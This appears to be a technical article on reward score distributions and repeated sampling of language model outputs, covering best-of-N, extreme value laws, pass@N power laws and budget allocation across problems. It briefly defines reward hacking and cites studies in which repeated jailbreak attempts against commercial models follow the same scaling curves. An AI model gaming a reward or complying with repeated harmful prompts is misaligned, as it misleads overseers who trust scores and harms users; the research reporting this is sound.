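# Reward Score Distributions over Sampled Outputs: Rare High Scores, the Cost of Independent Sampling, and When Search Does Better

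## How sampling and scoring work, and why the best outputs lie in the tail

A reward score distribution is the spread of scores over the outputs that a generative model produces when it answers one prompt many times. Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over the possible next ones. The same prompt therefore tends to produce a different answer each time, and a thousand answers range from nonsense to the occasional excellent one. Anyone who can recognise the excellent answers can sample many and keep the best. How well this works depends on how rare good answers are and how quickly they become rarer as the score rises.

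### Generators, checkers and reward models

Suppose a model writes solutions to a hard math competition problem whose answer is a single integer, say 204. This model, called the generator, can be general-purpose or fine-tuned, meaning that its developers trained it further for the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common form of fine-tuning, in which the generator learns to imitate good responses that people wrote.

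Suppose a researcher submits the problem 1,000 times with the same prompt, and no attempt influences another. This is called independent sampling, and it means the thousandth solution comes from the same distribution as the first.

The next step is to sort the 1,000 solutions. An exact checker is enough for this problem, and it can be a short program that compares the last line of each solution with 204. In other tasks, the exact checker is a proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof, or a program that measures the objective directly, such as the size of a mathematical construction.

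Many tasks have no such test. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a summary is good, and even the integer problem has no answer key until somebody has solved it. Here developers turn to a reward model, a learned model that gives an output a numerical score. Liu and colleagues set out the usual way to build one. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better. The developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that returns one number, r. They then adjust the parameters until the numbers predict the annotators' choices as well as possible, under a rule called the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

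probability that response 1 beats response 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. For this reason, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) warn in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* against comparing the raw scores of such models across prompts, generators or reward models.

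A reward model measures quality imperfectly, and picking the highest-scoring output makes its errors matter more. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) considers a simple case where one correct candidate competes with n − 1 incorrect ones, and each incorrect candidate's score is a common mean plus Gaussian noise. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise. The highest-scoring incorrect candidate has the largest of n − 1 draws, so its score overstates its quality more as n grows. Reward hacking is when an output scores high without being good by the measure that the score stands for. Even an exact checker can accept a flawed solution, because one with two errors that cancel will still end in 204.

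Best-of-N is the simplest procedure that uses these parts. It draws N independent outputs, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. All N draws can run in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues study a refinement that uses the scores of a first batch, and the time it took, to decide whether to draw a second. This changes only how many outputs the generator produces, since each new one is still a fresh attempt at the same prompt.

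Search, by contrast, uses the scores of earlier outputs or partial outputs to decide what to sample next. On the maths problem, a search procedure might stop 50 solutions halfway, score them, and write ten continuations of each of the five highest-scoring. Each half-solution it continues is called a prefix. Another kind of search gives a complete solution, called the parent, back to the generator and asks for an improved version. Search can reach a rare output with far fewer samples than best-of-N needs, provided that the early scores help predict the final ones.

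### One prompt or many problems

Two different distributions appear in discussions of repeated sampling, and they are easy to confuse.

Each prompt has its own score distribution. For the maths problem, we can see it by sampling solutions and plotting a histogram of their scores. The problem stays fixed, so all the variation comes from the generator's randomness. With an exact checker that returns only pass or fail, the histogram has two bars and we can describe it completely with p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, usually called pass@1.

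A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems, each with its own success rate p for a given generator. A histogram of p over 500 problems shows how much the problems differ in difficulty for that generator. Drawing more samples per problem makes each estimate of p more precise, but it does not make the histogram narrower than the real differences between problems.

The confusion matters because a benchmark's average doesn't show the second distribution. A generator could have the same average pass@1 of 10% on two benchmarks, with p = 0.1 for every problem on the first, but p = 1 for a tenth of the problems and p = 0 for the rest on the second. With 100 attempts per problem, it would solve nearly every problem on the first benchmark but still only 10% of those on the second. Neither histogram of p shows how reward scores are distributed on each problem, and that distribution could have any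 shape even if the problems are very hard.

### The chance of at least one correct answer

For one problem and an exact checker, the arithmetic is short. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The attempts are independent, so all N fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one succeeds is what remains:

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, this is close to 1 − e^−Np, the form that Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) use in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Np is the expected number of correct solutions among the N samples.

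Let the maths problem have p = 0.001. The generator needs 1,000 attempts on average before the first correct solution arrives, but that average is a poor guide to planning. After 1,000 attempts the chance of having at least one correct solution is only 63%. To find the N that gives 95%, set (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and take logarithms: N = log 0.05 / log 0.999, which comes to 2,995, or about 3,000. For small p the rule of thumb is 3/p. Each time the success rate falls by a factor of ten, the number of samples rises by about ten:

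| Single-attempt success rate p | Samples for a 95% chance of one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

These figures assume that the user can recognise a correct solution. A user who has only a reward model may sample a correct solution but select an incorrect one. As Yano and colleagues point out, best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct solution outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one, so pass@N is an upper bound on its success rate.

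### From pass or fail to a scale of scores

The same formula covers numerical scores if a solution counts as a success when it scores above a chosen threshold x. Let P(x) be the probability that a single solution scores x or less. All N solutions score x or less with probability P(x)^N, so the best of them exceeds x with probability 1 − P(x)^N. This is pass@N with p = 1 − P(x). Hansen (2020), in *The Three Extreme Value Distributions*, derives the behaviour of the largest value in a sample from this relation. A high threshold makes p small, so exceeding it takes many samples. The shape of the upper tail, the high-score end of the distribution, determines how fast that number grows as the threshold rises.

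The usual summary of best-of-N is the expected maximum, which is the average best score over many repetitions of the procedure. Hansen shows that the best of N values from any continuous distribution lies, on average, above a share N/(N + 1) of that distribution. The best of 100 solutions therefore outranks, on average, about 99% of what the generator would write, and the best of 1,000 outranks about 99.9%. Jacobson and colleagues use rank to put all prompts on one scale. They replace each raw score with a win rate, the probability that a new output for the same prompt would score lower.

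For any score distribution, sampling 1,000 solutions instead of 100 moves the best one from roughly the top hundredth to roughly the top thousandth. The resulting gain in score varies enormously between distributions, and whether the 900 extra solutions are worthwhile depends on that gain.

### The three limit laws

Extreme value theory studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is similar to the central limit theorem but applies to maxima instead of averages. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable shape as N grows, that shape is one of three. Which one depends only on the upper tail of the scores.

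The Fréchet law applies when the tail falls as a power of the score. Suppose the chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, an example of the kind Hansen simulates. One solution in 100 then scores above 4.6, and one in 1,000 above 10. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the typical best score by about 2.15, so each tenfold increase adds more to the score than the one before.

Scores with a hard ceiling lead to the Weibull law if the density near the ceiling behaves like a power of the distance to it. In Hansen's example, the ceiling is 1 and the chance of scoring above x is (1 − x)³. One solution in 100 scores within 0.22 of the ceiling, and one in 1,000 within 0.10. Drawing more samples brings the best score closer to the ceiling.

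The Gumbel law lies between these cases. It covers tails that have no ceiling but fall faster than any power, such as that of the exponential distribution. If the chance of scoring above x is e^−x, one solution in 100 scores above 4.6, as in the power-law example, but one in 1,000 scores above only 6.9. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2.3 points. The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is also in this class and has an even thinner tail.

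Yano and colleagues match the Gumbel law to light tails, the Fréchet law to heavy tails and the Weibull law to bounded scores. A tail is light if the chance of exceeding a high score falls exponentially or faster as the score rises, and heavy if it falls more slowly. This matching is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. The lognormal distribution has a heavy tail by this definition but still obeys the Gumbel law, because its tail falls more slowly than an exponential and faster than any power. Pass-or-fail scores follow none of the three laws. Their maximum over N samples is either 0 or 1, so pass@N, the probability that it is 1, fully describes its distribution.

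Whether a distribution is heavy-tailed also depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing every Gaussian score s with e^s makes the distribution lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. The ranking of the solutions doesn't change, so best-of-N still returns the same one. We can therefore learn about quality from a heavy tail only if equal differences in score correspond to roughly equal differences in quality.

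The three laws also describe the limit as N grows, and a real N may be too small for them to be accurate. Hansen drew ten million groups of 100 Gaussian numbers and ten million groups of 1,000, then compared the largest values from the groups with the Gumbel prediction. The histograms visibly differed from the predicted curves, though less at 1,000 than at 100. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), which applies the theory to the rewards of language model outputs, reports a smaller simulation of the same kind and describes the fit as close from N = 32. The importance of the discrepancy depends on the use. The limit law isn't needed to find the average best score, for example, because numerical integration gives the exact value.

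### How fast the best Gaussian score grows

The Gaussian is the standard worked example, and its growth rate follows from a rough argument. The typical best of N is near the score that one output in N exceeds. Call it a. The chance that a Gaussian score with standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by a falls off approximately as e^(−a²/2σ²). Setting this equal to 1/N and solving gives

a ≈ σ √(2 log N)

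with the natural logarithm. The best score does grow without limit, but only as the square root of a logarithm.

The exact expected maximum is harder to write down. For two standard Gaussian draws it is 1/√π, or 0.56, and Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, lists exact expressions up to N = 5; there appears to be no known closed form for general N. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed the value from its defining integral, N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The integral gives the following, in standard deviations above the mean:

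| N | Exact expected best | √(2 log N) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 0.61 |

The square-root formula grows at the right rate but gives values that are too high, by 0.44 even at N = 10,000. DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it as an estimate unless N is "fantastically large". They recommend the score that a fraction e^−γ/N (about 0.56/N) of the distribution exceeds, where γ is Euler's constant. At N = 10,000 this gives 3.86.

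The last column of the table shows that a light tail makes further improvement require increasingly many samples. The first ten solutions to the maths problem raise the expected best score by 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 solutions raises it by only 0.61. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives the general relationship. When the top score is a above the mean, raising it by one more unit means multiplying N by roughly e^(a/σ²), a factor that increases with a. In a standard Gaussian, for example, one output in 44 scores more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, one in 741 more than 3, one in about 31,600 more than 4, and one in about 3.5 million more than 5. These steps multiply the number of samples needed by 17, 43 and 110. With an exponential tail, every step would multiply it by the same 2.7.

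Actual reward scores need not be Gaussian, so the shape of their distribution has to be measured. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots 8,192 scores for each of four prompts against the Gaussian prediction and reports systematic departures, especially in the tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes only that the upper part of the distribution follows a Gaussian curve.

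### Rare is not the same as heavy-tailed

People often say that good outputs lie "in the long tail" when they mean only that good outputs are rare. "Heavy-tailed" is a narrower term that describes how the probability of exceeding a score threshold changes as the threshold rises. Good outputs can be rare whether or not the distribution is heavy-tailed.

The standard Gaussian and the power law above, in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, both have a long tail in the loose sense. An exceptional output, one in 1,000, scores above 3.09 under the Gaussian and above 10 under the power law. Under the power law, one output in 8,000 exceeds 20, so doubling the score takes eight times as many samples. Under the Gaussian, only about one output in three billion exceeds 6.18. Independent sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find an output twice as good under the power law, but it is impractical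 under the Gaussian.

So a report that a generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts shows only how many samples it takes, on average, to get a solution. To know how many a higher score would take, we need scores on a finer scale than pass or fail, and enough of them to see the tail.

### Mean and spread

Best-of-N draws its result from the tail, so the generator with the better average output is not always the better one to sample from. Suppose generator A's scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and generator B's are Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. B is more consistent, and if each generator answers the maths problem once, B has the higher expected score.

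The expected best of N for any Gaussian is its mean plus its standard deviation times the standard value, a rescaling rule that *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page comparing ways to compute these numbers, illustrates with code. Write E(N) for the standard value. A then reaches E(N) and B reaches 0.5 + 0.5 E(N), so A is ahead as soon as E(N) exceeds 1. The standard values are 0.85 at N = 3 and 1.03 at N = 4, which puts the crossing at four samples:

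| N | Generator A (mean 0, SD 1) | Generator B (mean 0.5, SD 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.12 |

At N = 1,000 the gap is more than one point, and B cannot realistically close it by drawing more samples. To match A's 3.24, B would need an output about 5.5 of its own standard deviations above its mean, which would take more than 20 million samples according to the approximation of DasGupta and colleagues.

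The chances for single outputs explain why. The difference in spread hardly shows in a handful of samples, but it largely determines how often each generator produces very high scores. Both generators exceed a score of 1 in 16% of outputs, but A exceeds 2 about 17 times as often as B, and it exceeds 3 more than 4,000 times as often.

A's lead is useful if its wider spread reflects real variation in the quality of its solutions, because the best of 1,000 is then a better solution. If the reward model merely scores A's solutions more erratically, the top score is higher but the solution is no better. Yano and colleagues show that if the incorrect solutions have the wider spread in scores, they can dominate the selection at large N even when their mean score is lower.

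## Repeated sampling with an exact checker: what rare correct answers cost

For a single problem with an exact checker, we can use the pass@N formula to calculate how many samples a correct answer is likely to take if we know p. Benchmarks and real workloads mix problems with very different values of p, so gains at large N take far more samples than we would estimate by applying the formula to a typical problem.

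### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) collected data that much of the later work reuses. Their five benchmarks were grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), formal proofs in the proof language Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real bug reports from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem on the first four, but only 250 on SWE-bench Lite, because each attempt there is a whole session in which the generator reads and edits a code repository. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed, so the share of solved problems equals pass@N averaged over the benchmark.

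| Generator and benchmark | Attempts | Solved | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 1 | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 1 | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 | 82.9% | 10,000 | 98.44% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 1 | 15.9% | 250 | 56% |

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. Several attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt with a stronger model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

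Whether a small or large generator solves more problems with the same amount of computation depends on the task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved more than the 70-billion version on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model was almost always ahead on CodeContests. Eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problem even in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

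Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of the solved share often follows a power of N, though the fit was poor on MiniF2F-MATH. They also found that models in the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways from each other when N is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Raising the solved share from 20% to 40% would then take about the same multiple of N for a weak model as for a strong one, but the weak model starts from a much larger N.

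All these generators are long out of date, but the power-law pattern has also appeared elsewhere, including in repeated attempts to jailbreak commercial models (make them comply with harmful requests they should refuse).

### Exponential for each problem, a power law on average

The power law is odd because, for any single problem, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, faster than any power law. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted the curves for 128 MATH problems that the Pythia models had attempted, and for 159 harmful prompts that other researchers had used against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. Each problem and each prompt followed the expected exponential, but the averages over problems still followed a power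 law in nearly every case.

The explanation lies in how p varies across the benchmark. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates, so that f describes how many problems are easy and how many are hard. The average failure rate after N attempts is

1 − pass@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

When N is large, any problem with p well above 1/N has almost certainly been solved and adds nothing to the integral. Only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that it behaves there like a power of p:

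f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1)

For small p we can replace (1 − p)^N by e^(−Np). Substituting z = Np then takes every N out of the integral:

1 − pass@N ≈ C N^(−b) ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which is constant for a given b. So the failure rate falls as N to the power −b, even though the failure rate on any individual problem does not.

A cruder argument gives the same exponent. After N attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Integrating the density from 0 to 1/N gives their share as (C/b) N^(−b). Each tenfold increase in N lowers this cutoff by a factor of ten, and the number of problems still below it depends on the density near p = 0. The density is flat there if b = 1, but rises as p approaches zero if b is below 1, so that hard problems are plentiful at every scale of difficulty.

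Take b = 0.5 with the density 0.5 p^(−0.5) on the whole range from 0 to 1. The average pass@1 is then one third. The table compares this benchmark with one on which every problem has p = 1/3:

| N | Unsolved, b = 0.5 | Unsolved, every p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | about 10^−18 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | about 10^−176 |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | effectively zero |

On the mixed benchmark, drawing ten times as many samples cuts the failures by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Each halving of the failures takes four times as many samples.

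Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power-law density near zero produces a power law in N and that, under mild regularity conditions, only such a density can produce one. The crude argument shows why the converse should hold. The failure rate at N is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N, so varying N gives the share below each value of p. If the failure rate falls as N^(−b), the share of problems below p must shrink as p^b, and the density, its derivative, must scale as p^(b−1).

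This also explains an exception, the failure rate for jailbreaking Llama 3 8B Instruct, which fell faster than any power law. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so no group of prompts with tiny success rates slowed the fall in the average. The same must eventually happen on any finite benchmark whose problems all have p above zero, because the hardest problem eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and its failure rate falls exponentially. If some problems have p = 0, the success rate levels off below 100%.

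The power law describes how difficulty varies between problems, not the reward scores for any one prompt. For one problem with a known p, a 95% chance of success still takes about 3/p samples, whatever the value of b for its benchmark.

### A distribution for difficulty

Some months earlier, Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached the same kind of power law by assuming a particular distribution. He drew each problem's failure probability from a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1. A small β puts many problems close to certain failure, and a small α puts many close to certain success. The average then has a closed form:

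pass@N = A × [1 − Γ(β) Γ(N + α) / (B(α, β) Γ(N + α + β))]

Here B is the beta function, which normalises the distribution. A is a ceiling for generators that never solve some of the problems. For large N the bracket becomes 1 minus a constant times N^(−β), so Levi's β is the exponent b.

Levi fitted the formula to the curves of Brown and colleagues and found β of about 0.35 and α between 2 and 20. Those values imply an average pass@1 between 2% and 15% before the ceiling A is applied. With β = 0.35, taking ten times as many samples cuts failures by a factor of only 2.2, and halving them takes about seven times as many samples.

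A good fit does not establish the mechanism. Levi shows that a second model fits the same curves about as well for large N. This model, which he offers as an effective description, assumes that all problems are equally hard but successive attempts become less independent. However, Brown and colleagues drew every attempt separately from the same prompt, and Schaeffer and colleagues found the exponential decay on individual problems that independence implies. Both facts favour varying difficulty as the explanation for these data.

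### Predicting large N from few attempts

Brown and colleagues could read their curves off recorded attempts. If s of M recorded attempts succeeded, then the chance that a random subset of N contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) counts the subsets of size N. This is an unbiased estimate of pass@N, but it exists only for N up to M. Anyone who wants pass@10,000 from 80 attempts per problem has to extrapolate.

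The usual way to predict failures at large N is to plot the failure measure against N on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list the faults of this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. All the points come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The method also assumes that the failure measure already follows a power law at the values of N used for the fit. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. A line through the values at N = 1 and N = 10 predicts 0.4% failures at N = 1,000, but the true value is 2.6%, because the slowly falling second term dominates only at larger N. On real data, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

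Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed fitting the distribution of p instead and computing pass@N from it. Many problems show no success in M attempts, which could mean p = 0.005 or p = 0.0000005. Their method counts these problems and chooses a distribution that puts the same share in the lowest bin. On synthetic data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's. They equate this to needing two to four orders of magnitude less sampling.

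Kazdan and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the earlier one, then found that sorting problems into bins biases the fit towards hard problems and makes the predictions for large N too low. Instead of binning, they compute the probability of s successes in M attempts for each problem, averaged over a Beta distribution of p, and choose the Beta parameters that make all the observed counts most likely. The same calculation can then include a problem with 0 successes in 20 attempts and one with 0 in 500, with the second counting as stronger evidence of a low p.

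That freedom permits uneven sampling. Their procedure next samples the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. Easy problems soon stop receiving attempts, and the remaining attempts go to the hard ones, which determine pass@N at large N. According to their variance formula for a simpler estimator, the most useful problems to sample are those with p = 1/(2N).

They tested the method on recorded attempts at MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They treated the full records, with 10,000 attempts per problem, as the truth, and made their predictions from at most 10,000 attempts across a whole benchmark of 100 to 200 problems. Their predictions were more accurate than the other methods' across models and datasets, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

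A synthetic test shows more clearly how much the new fit and uneven sampling each contributed. It used 64 problems, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an average of four attempts per problem. When predicting pass@1,000, the binned fit had a typical error of 17 percentage points. The new fit reduced this to 0.4 points, and adding uneven sampling reduced it to 0.2. However, an even spread is a Beta distribution, so this test favors the method. On the real benchmarks, Kazdan and colleagues could not easily separate the effect of the sampling rule. Their records also cannot distinguish success rates below about 1 in 10,000, so nobody has tested the predictions for problems with lower rates.

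### Moving the budget between problems

Many users of repeated sampling have one sampling budget for many problems and want to solve as many as possible, while caring little which ones. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate such a budget in *More Bang for the Buck*, when nobody knows in advance how difficult each problem is.

Their baseline, solve-to-completion, attempts each problem until the checker accepts an answer, then starts the next. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. The average of 1/p over the density C p^(b−1) is infinite when b is 1 or less, so a few very hard problems take up most of the attempts. For b below 1, the number of problems solved grows only as the total number of attempts to the power b.

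The alternative is Reset-and-Discard, which attempts every problem once, discards the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. On the b = 0.5 benchmark above, a randomly chosen problem has a 33% chance of being solved on the first attempt. After ten failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 4.3%, and after a hundred it is 0.5%. An attempt is therefore nearly always more likely to succeed on a problem with fewer failures. Meir and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of difficulty, switching problems after every attempt is the best of all such schedules. With a very large pool, the number of solved problems then grows in proportion to the budget.

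They tested this by shuffling recorded attempts and replaying both schedules. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a budget of one attempt per problem solved 81% of the problems with Reset-and-Discard and 34% with solve-to-completion. With five attempts per problem both reached 99%. The gap was much wider on SWE-bench Lite, where they reused 266 issues from the data of Brown and colleagues and estimated b at only 0.12:

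| Share of issues solved | Attempts, solve-to-completion | Attempts, Reset-and-Discard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 |
| 10% | 6,448 | 182 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 |

The savings range from 17-fold to 36-fold. Meir and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because the records end at 250 attempts per issue, which limits how many attempts solve-to-completion could waste on any one issue.

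Solve-to-completion is a weak baseline, however, because a sensible user would limit each problem to, say, 100 attempts and stop early at a success. After 100 full rounds, Reset-and-Discard has solved the same problems as this capped method with the same number of attempts. Its advantages are that nobody has to choose the limit and that an interrupted run has already collected the easy successes. On the b = 0.5 benchmark, stopping at the first success alone reduces the average from 100 attempts per problem to about 17.

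The rounds also give an estimate of b that takes little compute, because the ratio of unsolved problems to newly solved ones rises linearly with slope 1/b. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this estimate was 0.34, the same as from the full pass@N curve. But the schedule doesn't change p, and each attempt at a given problem is still an independent draw, so it saves no attempts for someone who needs the answer to one particular hard problem.

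### When the checker makes mistakes

All these figures apply only when a checker can recognise a correct answer. Brown and colleagues used an answer key as the checker on MATH. When they instead chose answers by majority vote or with a reward model, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Automatic checks for code can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems have tests that can give different results for the same solution. Of 122 CodeContests problems with reference solutions in Python, 35 had a supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Rejecting correct answers raises the number of samples needed. On GSM8K, the only problem that Llama 3 70B never solved in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key.

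Accepting wrong answers does more damage, especially when correct ones are rare. If p is 0.001 and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect solutions, only about 9% of the accepted solutions are correct, and drawing more samples does not raise that share. Meir and colleagues simulated a checker that accepts a quarter of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. With Reset-and-Discard and five attempts per problem, the share of GSM8K problems with a correct accepted answer fell from 99% to 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of academic multiple-choice questions, it fell from 87% to 63%.

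Some of the 57% that Pythia-160M reached on MATH may come from solutions that got the right answer despite flawed reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems in which Llama 3 8B got the right final answer, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. But Llama 3 8B is a far stronger model than Pythia-160M, and GSM8K is easier than MATH.

### The price of an open Erdős problem

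Formal proof avoids most of these difficulties, even for unsolved questions. The research organisation Epoch AI used it for a benchmark of 68 open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty. Each problem is stated in Lean, and a generator must submit a proof or disproof that an independent checker accepts. A correct argument that the generator fails to formalise gets no credit, so the scores may understate the generator's mathematical ability.

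Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

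| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that 56 of the other problems had two to five completed attempts each, and none of the 172 attempts succeeded. From the benchmark run, they estimate the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000.

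That figure understates what Epoch AI spent, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software used a cheaper model's prices instead. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, and the run cost about $37,000. The run also included a disproof of problem 1, which Adamczewski and Bloom leave out of the score because it cost $405, more than the $300 allowed. One pass over the benchmark thus produced three solutions for about $37,000, and about $180,000 of further spending added two. Repeated successes on problems 74 and 126 do not explain the difference, since all ten together cost less than $2,000. Nearly all the extra money went into problems that stayed unsolved, which is expected when most success rates on the benchmark are close to zero.

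These attempts were not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the formula for pass@N does not strictly apply. Budgets and agent set-ups varied, and some problems got more attempts than others. Within an attempt, the agent worked for hours, kept a memory, handed tasks to subagents and revised its work, which is closer to search than to sampling a single answer. The repeated successes show some variety. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

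Two to five failures are also weak evidence about any one problem. Even if attempts are identical and independent, three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. According to the web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

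## What reward model scores look like when thousands of answers are sampled

When a reward model scores N outputs for the same prompt, the highest score depends on the shape of the score distribution's upper tail. Seeing that shape takes thousands of scored outputs per prompt, and few researchers have published that many.

### An irregular body and a Gaussian tail

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with one billion parameters, a problem from AIME 2024, a difficult American competition for high-school students. They drew 5,000 independent continuations from each of two prefixes the model had written and scored the results with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2.

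The bulk of each histogram was irregular, but the top 20% closely followed a truncated Gaussian, which is the part of a Gaussian curve above a cutoff. This Gaussian need not have the same mean or standard deviation as the scores as a whole. To measure the fit, Li, Qian and Mou used a Q–Q plot, which sets each observed score against the score that the fitted curve predicts for the same rank. A perfect fit gives a straight line, and R² measures how close the points come to one:

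| Prefix | Gaussian fitted to all scores | Truncated Gaussian fitted to the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9851 | 0.9957 |
| 2 | 0.9707 | 0.9989 |

R² is nearly always high on a Q–Q plot because both sets of numbers are sorted in increasing order. A large sample with an exponential tail would have an R² of about 0.97 when plotted against a truncated Gaussian. The tail values in the table are therefore good evidence against an exponential tail, but an R² of 0.9707 for a whole distribution indicates a worse fit than the number suggests.

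Li, Qian and Mou plotted histograms for nine more prefixes from randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems and checked them only by eye. The bodies of the distributions were skewed and some had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores again appeared to follow a Gaussian curve.

This evidence comes from only eleven prefixes, one small generator, one exam and one reward model. It also concerns continuations of a prefix. Sampling from the prompt mixes all the prefixes the generator might write, and those with the widest spread of scores dominate the extreme top of the mixture. The overall tail can therefore be heavier than a single Gaussian would predict, even if every prefix has a Gaussian tail. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which used whole prompts, found departures from the Gaussian prediction in the tails.

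### Thinner than a Gaussian fitted to everything

A much larger set of scores, though with fewer per prompt, also suggests light tails. Jacobson and colleagues used stored scores from 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt collection, each with 100 prompts and 960 scored outputs per prompt. They used held-back scores to test several formulas for estimating, from a first batch of scores, what share of the distribution lies above the highest score in that batch.

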